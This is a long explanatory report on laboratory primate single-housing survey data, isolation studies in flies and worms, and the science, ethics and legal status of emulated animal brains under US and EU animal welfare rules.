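Li and colleagues (2021), in *Chronic social isolation signals starvation and reduces sleep in Drosophila*, compared isolated flies with flies kept in groups of various sizes. After about seven days alone, the flies slept less and ate more, even though food was always plentiful. One day alone had no such effect, and one companion was enough to keep sleep normal. Gene activity in the isolated flies' brains resembled that of starving flies.

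The researchers traced the effect to a small set of brain cells called P2 neurons. When they silenced these cells, flies that had been alone for a week slept and ate normally. When they activated the cells in flies that had been alone for only a day, the flies lost sleep and overate as if they had been alone for much longer. This is better evidence of causation than most of the monkey studies, because the researchers could decide which flies lived alone and could switch the response on and off.

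Loneliness is only one possible interpretation. Ganguly-Fitzgerald, Donlea and Shaw (2006), in *Waking Experience Affects Sleep Need in Drosophila*, had already found that flies from groups slept more by day than isolated ones, and linked this to the richer experience of group living. On that view, isolated flies sleep less because they have had less to process. This would explain the lost sleep, but it less easily explains why they would also eat more. Neither experiment can show whether flies feel anything.

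The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its sociability varies by strain. Some wild strains gather in clumps to feed, while the standard laboratory strain feeds alone. De Bono and Bargmann (1998), in *Natural Variation in a Neuropeptide Y Receptor Homolog Modifies Social Behavior and Food Response in C. elegans*, traced the difference to one amino acid in one protein. Classifying *C. elegans* as social or solitary would therefore require specifying the strain.

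Even the laboratory strain develops differently in isolation. *Decreased Sensory Stimulation Reduces Behavioral Responding, Retards Development, and Alters Neuronal Connectivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Rose, Sangha and colleagues, 2005) compared worms raised alone on a dish with worms raised in colonies of a few dozen. When the researchers tapped the dish, the isolated worms backed away a shorter distance. They were also smaller and had weaker connections between the neurons that handle touch.

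The researchers then briefly tapped the dishes of some isolated worms during the larval stage. This reversed much of the damage, including the weak response to taps in adulthood. The isolated worms had apparently lacked the physical stimulation of other worms bumping into them, which the tapping partly replaced.

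## How many primates are still housed alone, and on what grounds

American and European rules both treat macaques as social, but in the largest survey so far, about a third of the primates that American laboratories kept indoors lived alone. Figures on single housing come from voluntary surveys, because the European Commission doesn't publish any and American facilities keep their own records of exemptions.

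### The 2020 survey

Baker and colleagues published their survey in January 2026, but facilities answered it between November 2019 and February 2020, before the covid vaccine experiments began. The researchers invited more than 80 people who worked at primate facilities and advertised through welfare networks, professional societies and LinkedIn. They analysed answers from 29 facilities in the US, 13 in the EU (counting one in Switzerland) and 7 in the UK. Of these facilities, 44 reported how many animals they held. The total was 50,842, with 93 percent in the US.

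| Percent in social housing | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| All primates | 93 | 96 | 80 |
| Indoor primates | 89 | 96 | 65 |
| Caged primates | 76 | 69 | 58 |
| Caged rhesus macaques | 47–49 | 47–49 | 47–49 |

These percentages imply that about 9,500 primates lived alone at the American facilities, about 200 at the EU ones and fewer than 30 at the British ones. The first row makes the US look better than it is, because many American primates live in outdoor breeding colonies, where they must be kept together to breed. The second row is a better guide to how monkeys live during experiments.

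This was a convenience sample of facilities that chose to answer, and nobody knows how many declined. Facilities in touch with welfare networks may well house their monkeys better than others do, so the true shares of monkeys living alone could be higher.

### Caged rhesus macaques

The share of caged rhesus macaques housed socially was about the same everywhere. This is evidence against the explanation that the gap exists because European law requires social housing and American law does not. If European authorities were refusing exemptions that American committees grant, the share should have been higher in Europe.

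However, this comparison leaves out monkeys in indoor groups, which the European rule may have helped most. The indoor figures combine cages with indoor groups, and no monkey in a group lives alone. Dividing the percentage of all indoor primates housed alone by the percentage of caged primates housed alone therefore gives a rough estimate of the share of indoor primates kept in cages. The estimate is 46 percent (11/24) in the EU, 13 percent (4/31) in the UK, and 83 percent (35/42) in the US.

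So European facilities seem to have kept far more of their indoor primates in groups. When a facility moves its compatible macaques into group pens, the difficult cases stay in cages, such as monkeys that fight or have an exemption. The monkeys still in cages could live alone as often as American ones do even if the European rule had worked well.

The British figure is also based on very few animals. In the UK, 62 percent of rhesus macaques and all long-tailed macaques lived socially, which implies that there were only about 70 rhesus macaques and that fewer than 30 of them lived alone. *Opportunities for Refinement of Non-Human Primate Vaccine Studies* uses the same survey and reports that five of six British facilities housed all their primates socially, so the macaques living alone were probably all at the sixth. In the US, 50 percent of indoor rhesus macaques lived socially, and the difference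 of 12 percentage points amounts to about eight of the British monkeys.

The figures for long-tailed macaques are better evidence for the stricter rule. In the EU, 94 percent lived socially, as did 100 percent in the UK and 77 percent in the US. But the regions differ in other ways too. The median American facility held 1,377 primates, compared with 89 in the EU and 28 in the UK, and a large facility must spend more to replace its cages. British research funders also make social housing a condition of their grants, and British facilities typically buy monkeys in established pairs or groups.

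The survey cannot separate the effect of the law from the effects of these other causes. The European system as a whole seems to deserve credit for keeping more monkeys in groups, but there is little sign that it has solved the problem of finding partners for caged rhesus macaques.

### American surveys since 2003

The first of the American surveys suggests that the 1991 regulation changed little at first. Baker, Weed and Crockett (2007) reported data collected in 2003 on 35,863 primates at 22 facilities in *Survey of environmental enhancement programs for laboratory primates*. They found 73 percent in social housing overall, but thought that social housing of indoor primates had changed little over the previous ten years, a period that began about two years after the regulation took effect.

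Most of the improvement came in the following decade and then stopped, as the later comparison by Baker and colleagues suggests.

| Percent of indoor US primates in social housing | 2003 | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All species | 46 | 64 | 65 |
| Rhesus macaques | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| Long-tailed macaques | 38 | 77 | 77 |
| Pig-tailed macaques | 15 | 42 | 69 |
| Baboons | 7 | 21 | 61 |
| Common marmosets | 78 | 87 | 78 |

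(The original table labels the species figures as percentages of facilities, but the text treats them as shares of animals.)

Rhesus and long-tailed macaques made up 84 percent of the indoor primates in 2020, so the large gains for baboons and pig-tailed macaques barely changed the overall figure. The share of indoor rhesus macaques housed socially hardly changed in 17 years, even though the *Guide* made social housing the default during that time. The share rose much more for long-tailed macaques. Rhesus macaques are probably harder to pair, and laboratories may also use them more often in experiments that lead to exemptions.

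The figures quoted for 2014 vary widely, but most of them agree once it is clear whether they cover all primates or only those caged indoors. Baker (2016), in *Survey of 2014 behavioral management programs for laboratory primates*, reported that 83 percent of all primates lived socially and that 35 percent of those indoors lived alone. The survey covered 27,916 primates in indoor cages and 31,720 in group enclosures. If 35 percent of the caged primates lived alone, that is about 9,800 animals, or 16 percent of the total, which leaves about 84 percent housed socially. The 64 percent in the table is the share of indoor primates housed socially, and it matches Baker's indoor result to within a point.

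The 2003 figures are harder to reconcile. Baker reported that 59 percent of indoor primates lived alone that year, but the table implies 54 percent, perhaps because the later analysis counted indoor groups differently. The share therefore fell by either 24 or 18 percentage points by 2014. NPR's *Scientists push to house more lab monkeys in pairs* (2017) reported the larger drop.

A separate survey by the Association of Primate Veterinarians covered about 90 percent of the primates in American research facilities. Bennett (2016), in *Association of Primate Veterinarians 2014 Nonhuman Primate Housing Survey*, reported that 84 percent lived in pairs or groups, up 20 points since a USDA survey in 2000 and 2001. The association had an interest in the result, because it wanted to refute a claim in a petition to USDA that single housing had not declined since the 1991 rule. But with such wide coverage,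 it would have been hard to inflate the figure by choosing favorable facilities. The close match with Baker's 83 percent also suggests that the voluntary survey was not badly biased that year.

The association's figure refutes the claim about primates as a whole, but it includes the breeding colonies, so it does not show how many of the monkeys in experiments were housed with other monkeys.

### The reasons facilities give

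Baker and colleagues asked facilities what prevented them from housing primates socially. The survey results are given as percentages of facilities, so a reason that kept one monkey alone counts as much as a reason that kept 500 alone.

| Reason for single housing | EU | UK | US | A legal ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour or welfare | 36 | 100 | 73 | Yes |
| Illness or injury | 14 | 33 | 37 | Yes |
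| Needs of the experiment | 60 | 33 | 83 | Yes, with approval |
| No partner available | 91 | 100 | 100 | Not by itself |
| Monitoring for signs of illness | 29 | 0 | 65 | Only as part of a health or scientific exemption |
| Monkey must soon live alone anyway | 11 | 33 | 45 | Not by itself |
| Fear of injury or other harm | 40 | 0 | 29 | Only as a welfare exemption |
| Lack of cages or space | 11 | 0 | 41 | No |
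| Lack of time or staff | 11 | 0 | 33 | No |
| Waiting for information from the researcher | 13 | 0 | 26 | No |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 5 | No |

(The practical reasons, from the fourth row down, probably have a smaller base than the first three. More facilities named a lack of partners than named any practical constraint at all, which is otherwise impossible.)

The last column is clearest for Europe. In the US, a facility that runs out of cages may still comply if its plan deals with the problem somehow.

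Baker and colleagues describe cost as a common problem in the US, but only 5 percent of American facilities named it as an obstacle to social housing. Many more named space and staff, which largely depend on money. No facility in any region thought that monkeys don't benefit from company.

Permitted reasons can also be too broad. The share of American facilities using behavioural exemptions rose from 49 percent in 2014 to 73 percent in 2020, while the share using clinical ones fell from 51 to 37 percent. Some exempted monkeys surely fight with every partner, but a facility could label a monkey aggressive after one bad introduction. The American Society of Primatologists' *Social Housing for Nonhuman Primates Housed in Captive Settings* (2014), a policy statement that the society revised in September 2026, recommends objective criteria for this label and routine reviews of it.

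In the same statement, the society says that neither a lack of money or suitable cages nor the fear of injuries or a citation from inspectors justifies single housing. In 1999, the society objected to making a shared enclosure the default. It now recommends permanent, unrestricted social housing, with part-time company or contact through a barrier as a second choice.

Some of the monkeys living alone are infants. All ten American facilities in the survey that ran nurseries sometimes housed infants singly, and five of the ten took at least some infants from their mothers at birth. Five had a policy of delaying companionship, for example while infants were in incubators or to discourage them from clinging to each other, and two had no partners for them. The survey results do not show how long the infants stayed alone, which matters given what happened to the infants at Wisconsin.

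### The shortage of partners

Almost every facility gave a lack of partners as a reason for housing monkeys alone, including facilities with thousands of monkeys. The available monkeys must usually have been unsuitable because of their sex, temperament, or place in an experiment.

The permitted exemptions therefore cause some of the shortage. If a laboratory infects its monkeys one at a time and pairs only those with the same infection status, the first monkey infected has no partner until a second is infected. If staff separate a pair that fights, the facility needs two new partners.

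Facilities' own methods also cause some of the shortage. In the EU, 92 percent of facilities counted an introduction as successful only if the animals behaved in a friendly way, compared with 57 percent in the UK and 54 percent in the US. Friendly behaviour is a doubtful test for rhesus macaques. Only 29 percent of facilities used contraception, which widens the choice of partners by letting a male and a female live together without breeding. However, contraception may involve surgery or drugs that affect an experiment.

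Nineteen percent of facilities blunted monkeys' canine teeth. Professional bodies discourage this, and in rhesus macaques it changes the type of wound without making wounds less severe. Buying monkeys that already know each other is a better way to prevent fights, though suppliers may charge more for them.

### Scientific exemptions

The survey also covered particular kinds of experiment, but it counted only the facilities that did each kind, and the numbers are small. Twelve of 16 American facilities said that the risk of cross-infection kept monkeys apart. Two of four in the EU said the same, and neither of the two in the UK did.

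Cross-infection is a problem in some experiments. If researchers want to know whether a latent infection has come back after treatment, a monkey that catches it again from its partner would produce a false result. But laboratories in the UK, France and Canada have housed monkeys together while infecting them with dangerous viruses. According to *Opportunities for Refinement of Non-Human Primate Vaccine Studies*, a Canadian government laboratory had kept macaques in pairs at the highest level of biological containment for over seven years. The US Food and Drug Administration has accepted British vaccine studies on monkeys housed in pairs or groups.

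These laboratories avoid confounding their results by giving every monkey in a group the same vaccine and the same dose of virus. They report no problems from cross-infection and no attacks on sick monkeys by healthy companions, though these reports come mostly from people who favour the method. Treating whole groups alike also makes the results harder to interpret, because a difference between two groups could come from the groups themselves rather than the treatment. A laboratory can reduce that problem by using several small groups or pairs for each treatment. Testing samples promptly instead of in batches shortens the time a monkey spends alone while staff wait to learn whether it is infected.

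Collecting urine was the only scientific reason British facilities gave for housing primates alone, and seven of 13 American facilities gave it too. Staff can instead separate a monkey from its companions with a mesh panel for a short time, or train it to urinate on request. In some studies of how drugs leave the body, researchers can pool the urine of a group. Cages designed for this gave the same average results as single cages, with the same variation.

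Eight of 13 American facilities separated monkeys on tethers, the lines that connect an animal to equipment for continuous dosing or blood sampling. Two tethered monkeys could become entangled, but at least one facility has routinely housed a tethered monkey with an untethered one. A port under the skin can replace the tether in some experiments, but not when the monkey needs continuous doses or very frequent blood samples.

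Eleven of 17 American facilities housed monkeys alone to measure how much they ate or drank. Feeders that recognise a microchip can release food to one particular monkey, but they are expensive. A cheaper option is to separate the monkeys during the day and reunite them at night.

Prior and colleagues surveyed drug-safety laboratories and found that all those using monkeys housed them together on ordinary days, but only a third did so on recording days in dedicated heart studies. Of the 11 respondents who had recorded monkeys in company, ten thought the data were at least as good as from monkeys recorded alone. Six of 23 respondents had tried giving the recorded monkey a companion without a transmitter, which avoids overlapping signals. Others worried that a companion might pick up traces of the drug.

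Laboratories have already dropped several reasons for housing monkeys alone that once seemed necessary. In 2014, 57 percent of American facilities that put recording jackets on monkeys said the jackets prevented social housing, but in 2020 none did. The figure for eye coils, which track where a monkey is looking, fell from 45 percent to zero, and for cranial implants from 31 to 8 percent. Different facilities may have answered in the two years, but drops this large suggest that many of the earlier exemptions rested on habit or caution and that the monkeys could have been housed socially during the experiments.

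Yet the share of American facilities with at least one scientific exemption rose from 72 to 83 percent over the same six years. A solution for one instrument does not help monkeys housed alone for infection studies.

Animal care committees could probably do more to question these reasons. Baker (2007), in *Enrichment and primate centers*, found that facilities whose committees reviewed enrichment thoroughly housed significantly more of their research primates socially than facilities whose committees rarely reviewed it. Thorough review may have caused the difference, or facilities that cared about welfare may have both reviewed enrichment thoroughly and housed more primates socially.

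### The *Guide* and its next edition

The 2011 eighth edition of the *Guide* recommends that social animals live in stable pairs or groups unless they must live alone "for experimental reasons or because of social incompatibility", as quoted by the American Society of Primatologists. *The enriched mind*, a paper on enrichment for captive primates, quotes a similar position from AAALAC International, which also accepts veterinary concerns about an animal's well-being as grounds for housing it alone.

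Facilities with NIH grants have to follow the *Guide*, although it is not a law. According to NIH's *Request for Information on Feasibility of Annual Reporting of Live Vertebrate Animal* (2026), the federal policy behind this requirement also applies to work supported by the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which have agreements with NIH.

The *Guide* does not directly bind a private company that takes no federal money and does not want accreditation. Section 3.81 still requires the company's plan to follow accepted professional standards, and the *Guide* is the obvious source for them. But an inspector would have to make that argument, and the company could reply that the *Guide* uses the word "should".

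The ninth edition of the *Guide* is not out yet. In July 2026, the National Academies' project page, *Update of the Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, still listed the committee as "in formation". The committee will release revised chapters online in phases, so new advice on housing could appear before the rest. *NIH Holds Off on Final Welfare Guidance for Laboratory Cephalopods* (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026) reported that in November 2026 NIH was still waiting for the new edition before finishing its guidance on octopuses and other cephalopods.

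### How one facility handles exemptions

The Southwest National Primate Research Center in San Antonio, Texas, holds baboons, macaques, marmosets and chimpanzees. The Southwest National Primate Research Center's *Nonhuman Primate Environmental Enhancement Plan* (2011), which the centre updated in January 2025, makes social housing the default and gives four reasons for an exemption:

- **Experiment:** the design or the monkey's infection status rules out a companion, and the committee has approved this.
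- **Incompatibility:** staff have seen serious aggression or submission, an injury, or weight loss because one monkey takes the food.
- **Health:** the monkey is severely ill or injured.
- **Quarantine:** the monkey has just arrived, or is waiting for shipment elsewhere.

The centre's monthly report lists every singly housed primate, how long it has been alone, and why. The attending veterinarian and the committee review the report, and a subcommittee discusses it at a monthly meeting. Once a monkey has been alone for more than 30 days, a behaviour specialist assesses it every quarter. The specialist looks for abnormal behaviour and hair loss, and checks that the monkey can see and hear others and has enough enrichment.

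If the SIV laboratory's macaque spent its two years there alone, its housing would be reviewed about 24 times, whereas the federal rule requires only one review before the study ends. Someone would probably notice in the seventh month that it was pulling out its hair. Staff trained to deal with abnormal behaviour could then recommend more enrichment, a drug or a change of housing. But the plan does not limit how long a monkey can stay alone, and the monthly reviewers do not have to ask for new evidence that the experiment requires single housing.

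Elsewhere, the plan also allows some macaques in the breeding colony to live alone temporarily "until a proper breeding configuration can be formed". This amounts to a shortage of suitable partners, which is not among the four reasons. The centre also describes social housing as "recommended" by the Animal Welfare Act, which is weaker than what USDA told the D.C. Circuit, that the rule had made social housing the norm.

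Baker and colleagues think surveys are the only practical way to collect housing data on a large scale, but facilities with a monthly report like this one already have the data, and USDA or NIH could ask them for the totals. In September 2026, NIH began asking institutions whether they could report each year how many vertebrates they use, by species and by category of pain and distress. For primates, it could also ask how many live alone, for how long and why.

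## Emulated animals: what exists, what is owed to them, and whether the law covers them

Nobody has emulated an animal in the strict sense, not even a roundworm with about 300 neurons. But models of small animals have improved a good deal since 2024. In September 2026, at least one online commenter worried that people were torturing virtual flies. American and European laws do not protect such models and would not protect an emulated macaque.

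### How far animal emulation has come

Researchers have worked mainly on four species. Any emulation starts from a connectome, the map of the connections between an animal's neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Models so far | Simulated body | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, for about ten worms | 136 neurons in detail | Yes | Chemical signals, learning |
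| Fruit fly | About 167,000, with the nerve cord | Complete, for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Whole brain, with simplified neurons | Yes | Strength of connections, memory |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Scanned whole, but unfinished in 2025 | Single circuits | Yes, for one behaviour | A finished connectome |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2 percent of the brain | Pieces of cortex | Not with a mapped brain | Nearly everything |

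The most complete worm model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, from 2024. Its simulated body has 96 muscles and moves through simulated fluid, sending sensory signals back to the neurons. The model reproduces the zigzag path of a real worm crawling towards an attractive chemical, but little else.

As of 2025, no worm model included neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can pass between neurons without a direct connection. Worms have more than 300 of them. When researchers stimulated neurons in living worms and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict. The omission matters for social housing because differences in a neuropeptide receptor make some strains of worm social and others solitary, and a model without neuropeptides cannot reproduce this.

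The fly models cover far more neurons in much less detail. Mineault describes a 2024 simulation by Shiu and colleagues that gave every neuron the same properties. It set each connection's strength by counting the synapses (the contact points between neurons) and multiplying by a single constant. Even so, models of this kind have correctly predicted how some feeding and grooming circuits work.

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a replica of a fly's brain controlling a simulated body as it walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the replica cannot form memories. It is therefore unlikely to react to a week alone the way living flies do.

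Eon used a connectome of only the brain, so it could not derive the brain's connections to the legs from that map. The male connectome published in September 2026 includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that it has about 166,700 neurons. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games, though the creator of one popular demonstration said the fly had trained on a single level and made little use of what it saw.

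A more serious model followed in November. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Mason McGill and colleagues at the Janelia research campus connected each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running down from the brain showed activity similar to that in living flies. Activating those neurons also made the digital fly turn. These results are better evidence than realistic walking, because Tuthill's group got realistic walking from the wrong animal's connectome. But machine learning filled in much of what the map lacks, and the match with living flies was tested in only one set of neurons.

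Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record most of the brain at once. One data set covers more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish for two hours, though each was measured only about once per second. In 2025, researchers expected to have that fish's connectome within about a year. The best model with a body, simZFish, has seven body segments and two cameras for eyes, and can use sight to hold its place in a current.

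Researchers have scanned whole zebrafish larvae, including one that was five days old. Zebrafish start to form shoals at nine or ten days, so an emulation of that larva's brain would copy a member of a social species before it had become social. The emulation could come to want company only if the model included growth.

The largest piece of mouse brain mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping the whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing. That is $100 to $300 per neuron for correction. A rhesus macaque has roughly 6 billion neurons, so at that rate its connectome would cost at least $600 billion. Newer AI methods have cut the cost of correction to about that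 of imaging, so the real figure should be much lower.

Recording neural activity is probably a bigger obstacle to emulating a monkey than money. Researchers can record about a million of a mouse's neurons at once, roughly 1 percent of the total, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult. Emulating a macaque would therefore depend on inferring how neurons behave from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

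### Sandberg's principle

The philosopher Anders Sandberg asked what people would owe to emulated animals long before any of these models existed. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) starts from the treatment of real animals. Most people think it is wrong to pinch a mouse's tail for fun, but they disagree about why. Some say it is wrong because the mouse suffers. Others hold that animals do not matter in themselves and that people's duties towards them are duties towards humanity, a view that Inverse quotes Sandberg describing. Even on the second view, pinching an emulated mouse's tail may be wrong because "the same cruel impulse is present", as Sandberg is quoted saying in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*.

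An emulation has essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain. If that structure is what produces suffering in a mouse, the emulation can suffer too.

Nobody can check this, however, because an accurate emulation of a mouse would squeal whether or not it felt anything. Sandberg thinks a human emulation might provide useful evidence, because researchers could ask it whether it was conscious and in pain. But he expects scientists to emulate animals first, so they will have to decide how to treat emulated animals without that evidence.

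He concludes that people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. He reasons that being careless with a program that feels could cause a great deal of unnoticed suffering, which is worse than wasting some effort on being kind to one that feels nothing.

Sandberg wants to model the ethics for virtual laboratory animals on the ethics for real ones. Researchers would avoid causing unnecessary pain, and they could give an emulation virtual painkillers or leave out its pain systems. But an animal that cannot feel pain is a poor stand-in for one that can. Leaving out the need for company would probably make an emulated macaque an even worse stand-in, because living alone affects so much else about a macaque.

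Sandberg's principle also depends on how well people treat the original animal. If an emulated macaque is owed whatever laboratories now give a real one, a committee could approve housing it alone for two years. An emulated fly would be owed almost nothing, because even strict laboratory rules place few restrictions on work with invertebrates, as MacSurfer notes. The principle requires better treatment if it means treating the emulation as people *ought* to treat the original, but then people can't apply it until they settle what real macaques are owed.

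It is also hard to say when a model becomes good enough for the principle to apply, because models improve gradually. Mineault writes that "virtual fly brains are not conscious", which is probably right, and none of them is an emulation by the strict definition. But Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria for a minimal emulation are meant to measure scientific completeness, and a model could conceivably be able to suffer without meeting all of them.

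### Whether a computation can suffer

Sandberg's second step fails if running the right computation is not enough to produce experience. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, summarises the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness might depend on how real neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms, and so on what the brain is made of. If so, an emulated macaque kept alone could pace and bite itself without feeling any distress.

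Tyler Bancroft replies that brain cells obey the laws of physics, so a computer can in principle simulate them to any precision, and people must therefore take seriously the possibility that the simulation is conscious. This argument moves too fast, because even a very precise simulation of a storm produces no actual rain. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like a storm or more like a calculation, which is the same on any machine.

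Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why. They apply this mainly to artificial beings that resemble humans, but mention a weaker version for mammals. Mandelbaum could answer that the material is the relevant difference because experience depends on it, but he would need a reason to think so beyond the fact that the artificial being is made of silicon.

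The best reply to Mandelbaum's argument is probably that Sandberg's principle requires only that an emulation *could* have experiences, which the argument makes less likely but doesn't rule out. Part of the argument also depends on how detailed the emulation is. If the important processes happen inside neurons, a simplified model would miss them, but a more detailed one might still feel something.

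### The cost of caution

The other main objection is that caution could harm living animals. If rules make emulations as difficult to use as monkeys, laboratories have less reason to switch, and more monkeys stay in cages. Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter* reports the hope that scientists could study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones.

This is a strong objection to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposed ban on building artificial minds that might be conscious. It is weaker against Sandberg, who thinks scientists have to build emulations to find out whether emulations can suffer. Treating an emulated macaque like a real one would still allow any experiment a laboratory may now do on a real one. The laboratory would also save the cost of buying, feeding and housing monkeys, so it would have reasons to switch even if it had to fill in the same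 forms.

Virtual animals are attractive because they can be run in large numbers, but this is also a reason for caution. Suppose a laboratory replaces 24 macaques with 5,000 runs of an emulated one, and there is a 1 percent chance that emulated macaques suffer as real ones do. The expected number of suffering animals is then 50, about twice the original number. The switch reduces expected suffering only if the chance is below about half a percent. Such small probabilities are guesses, and some people would reasonably give more weight to the certain suffering of 24 monkeys. But a laboratory could easily reduce the expected suffering by running fewer copies, or by giving them painkillers where this did not spoil the experiment.

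The reduction in the use of living animals would also come late. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg himself has pointed out that accurate simulations will probably require tests on laboratory animals first. To emulate a macaque, researchers would have to record from the brains of living macaques, some of which might live alone during the recordings.

### Vulnerability and institutions

Researchers could accept Sandberg's principle and still ignore it when it was inconvenient. Chomanski is more interested in this problem, and asks whether it would still be wrong to create a being that is completely in somebody's power if people had found ways to limit the suffering of emulations.

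He borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One being is vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish that only the other can provide, and the other is free to withhold it. An emulated macaque is vulnerable in this sense to whoever runs it, because it depends on them for company. A real macaque caged alone also depends on staff for a companion, but it can usually hear its neighbours, and nobody can copy it, edit it or restore it to an earlier state.

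Chomanski's argument rests on imaginary cases, including one about animals. All the stray kittens and puppies in a city will die before they can feel anything unless a genie places them with families. Accepting the genie's offer is plainly right in a world where everyone is just and plainly wrong in one where people enjoy cruelty. The animals are equally dependent in both worlds, so whether it is wrong to accept depends on how people are likely to use their power, not on dependence alone.

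Real people are somewhere in between, so whether it is acceptable to create emulated animals depends largely on the institutions that restrain their owners. Chomanski stresses that the officials who run those institutions are no more angelic than the researchers. This is a good argument against relying on goodwill, but individual ethics still matter because no institution monitors every experiment.

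Chomanski doubts that existing institutions would protect emulated animals. He finds little solid evidence that review boards protect research subjects. The Animal Welfare Act excludes most laboratory rodents, and critics say USDA enforces it too weakly. The history of the primate rule largely supports him on enforcement, though the European record is a little more encouraging.

For humanlike emulations, Chomanski suggests competing protection agencies, which the emulations would pay out of their own earnings. A macaque cannot earn money, compare agencies or sign a contract, so for animals he proposes letting other people sue on an emulation's behalf and keep part of the damages. Some plaintiffs might then hope for abuse, and he thinks the owners' liability insurers could help to limit this.

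A law of this kind might overcome the problem of standing, which has kept nearly everyone out of court over laboratory monkeys. American law already lets private people sue over fraud against the government and keep a share of what they recover. Finding the abuse would be harder, because nobody can visit a private server as Marc Jurnove visited the zoo. Chomanski suggests that investigators might find secret laboratories by their energy use. They could not tell from energy use whether an emulated monkey had a companion, so the law would also have to require laboratories to keep records and disclose them.

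### The legal definitions of "animal"

The US Animal Welfare Act defines an animal as "any live or dead dog, cat, monkey", guinea pig, hamster or rabbit, or another warm-blooded animal that USDA determines is for use in research, in exhibitions or as a pet. The phrase about other warm-blooded animals implies that the listed ones are warm-blooded too, and a computer program has at most simulated blood. The definition therefore probably excludes even a perfect copy of a monkey, though a lawyer might argue that such a copy is a monkey. USDA can add species only if they are warm-blooded, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to protect emulations.

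Mapping a brain in enough detail to emulate it means removing it and cutting it into thin slices. The Act would still cover the dead macaque, because its definition of an animal includes the words "or dead", but it would not cover an emulation that behaved like a living macaque.

Article 1 of the European directive covers "live non-human vertebrate animals" and "live cephalopods". The vertebrates include larvae that feed independently and mammalian foetuses in the last third of their development. An emulated macaque would fall outside this definition because it is not alive in the biological sense and its backbone would exist only as data. An emulated octopus would also fall outside it because it is not biologically alive.

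The EU's reasons for choosing which animals to cover are more favourable to emulations than the directive's wording is. According to the preamble, the directive includes cephalopods because of scientific evidence that they can experience pain, suffering, distress and lasting harm. If similar evidence about emulations appeared, the inclusion of cephalopods would be a precedent for including emulations too. The European Commission can update the housing standards in the annexes, as it did in 2024, but including emulations would mean changing Article 1, which only the European Parliament and the member states' governments, acting together, can do.

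Both laws would still protect the living monkeys that researchers used to build the emulation, but they would not protect the emulation.

### Emulations and the 3Rs

Laws on animal experiments draw heavily on the "3Rs", which the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959. Under the 3Rs, scientists should replace animals with other methods where possible, reduce the number of animals in an experiment, and refine the methods so that the animals suffer less. Using an emulated macaque instead of a live one would count as replacement.

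Suppose a laboratory wants to keep 40 macaques alone for a year to test a drug for the effects of isolation. An authority in Europe, or an animal care committee in the US, would have to approve both the experiment and the single housing. If the laboratory used 40 emulated macaques instead, it would need no approval, even if it ran them without the sight, sound or smell of another monkey.

European law might even require the switch. Under the directive, laboratories must use a scientifically satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible. If the emulation gave good enough results, the laboratory would have to use the unprotected subject, and official statistics would show 40 fewer animals in experiments. American law is less strict, since it requires researchers only to consider alternatives to procedures that may cause pain or distress.

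Whether using an emulation in place of an animal counts as replacement under the 3Rs depends on how replacement is defined. A Santa Clara University article on brain tissue research describes it as using "non-animal models when possible", which would include any emulation. Savulescu's *The Six Principles, Philosophy, and Applying Human Ethics to Animals* describes it as replacing "sentient animals with other models", which at least mentions sentience, the reason for replacing them. Russell and Burch's own definition was narrower because it required the replacement to use non-sentient material, so an emulation that could suffer would not qualify.

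Savulescu also reports a criticism by the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia that the 3Rs do not state the moral principles behind them. This omission matters little while every alternative is a cell culture or a simple computer model, which nobody expects to suffer. An emulated macaque might suffer, so a laboratory using one would have to know whether the aim was to use fewer animals or to cause less suffering.

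If the aim is to reduce suffering, refinement should apply to emulations too. A laboratory that counts an emulated macaque as a replacement for a real one could still have to justify keeping the emulation alone. Even without a new law, an animal care committee could voluntarily review such experiments, and research funders could make review a condition of their grants, as British funders already do with social housing for real monkeys.

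## Applying the rules and their exemptions to emulated social and solitary animals

Suppose an emulated macaque needs company as much as the macaque it came from, and a legislature has extended the existing housing rules to it. Sandberg's principle is to treat an emulation as if it had the original's mental properties, which would include its social needs. Nobody has yet run an emulated animal with and without a companion, so claims about how one would react are inferred from living animals and from how software works. The wording of the rules, the price of computing and the statistics of paired animals are better documented.

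### The American rule, clause by clause

Section 3.81 covers species "known to exist in social groups in nature". An emulated rhesus macaque would qualify as long as its brain still counted as a rhesus macaque's. The facility's plan would have to follow accepted professional standards, but none cover companionship for emulated animals. A careful facility would follow the guidance for living macaques, though a less careful one could argue that the lack of a standard lets it write whatever plan it likes.

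The plan must also follow the attending veterinarian's directions. A veterinarian could watch the simulated body for hunching or self-biting, as staff do with real monkeys, but would need help telling distress from a software fault.

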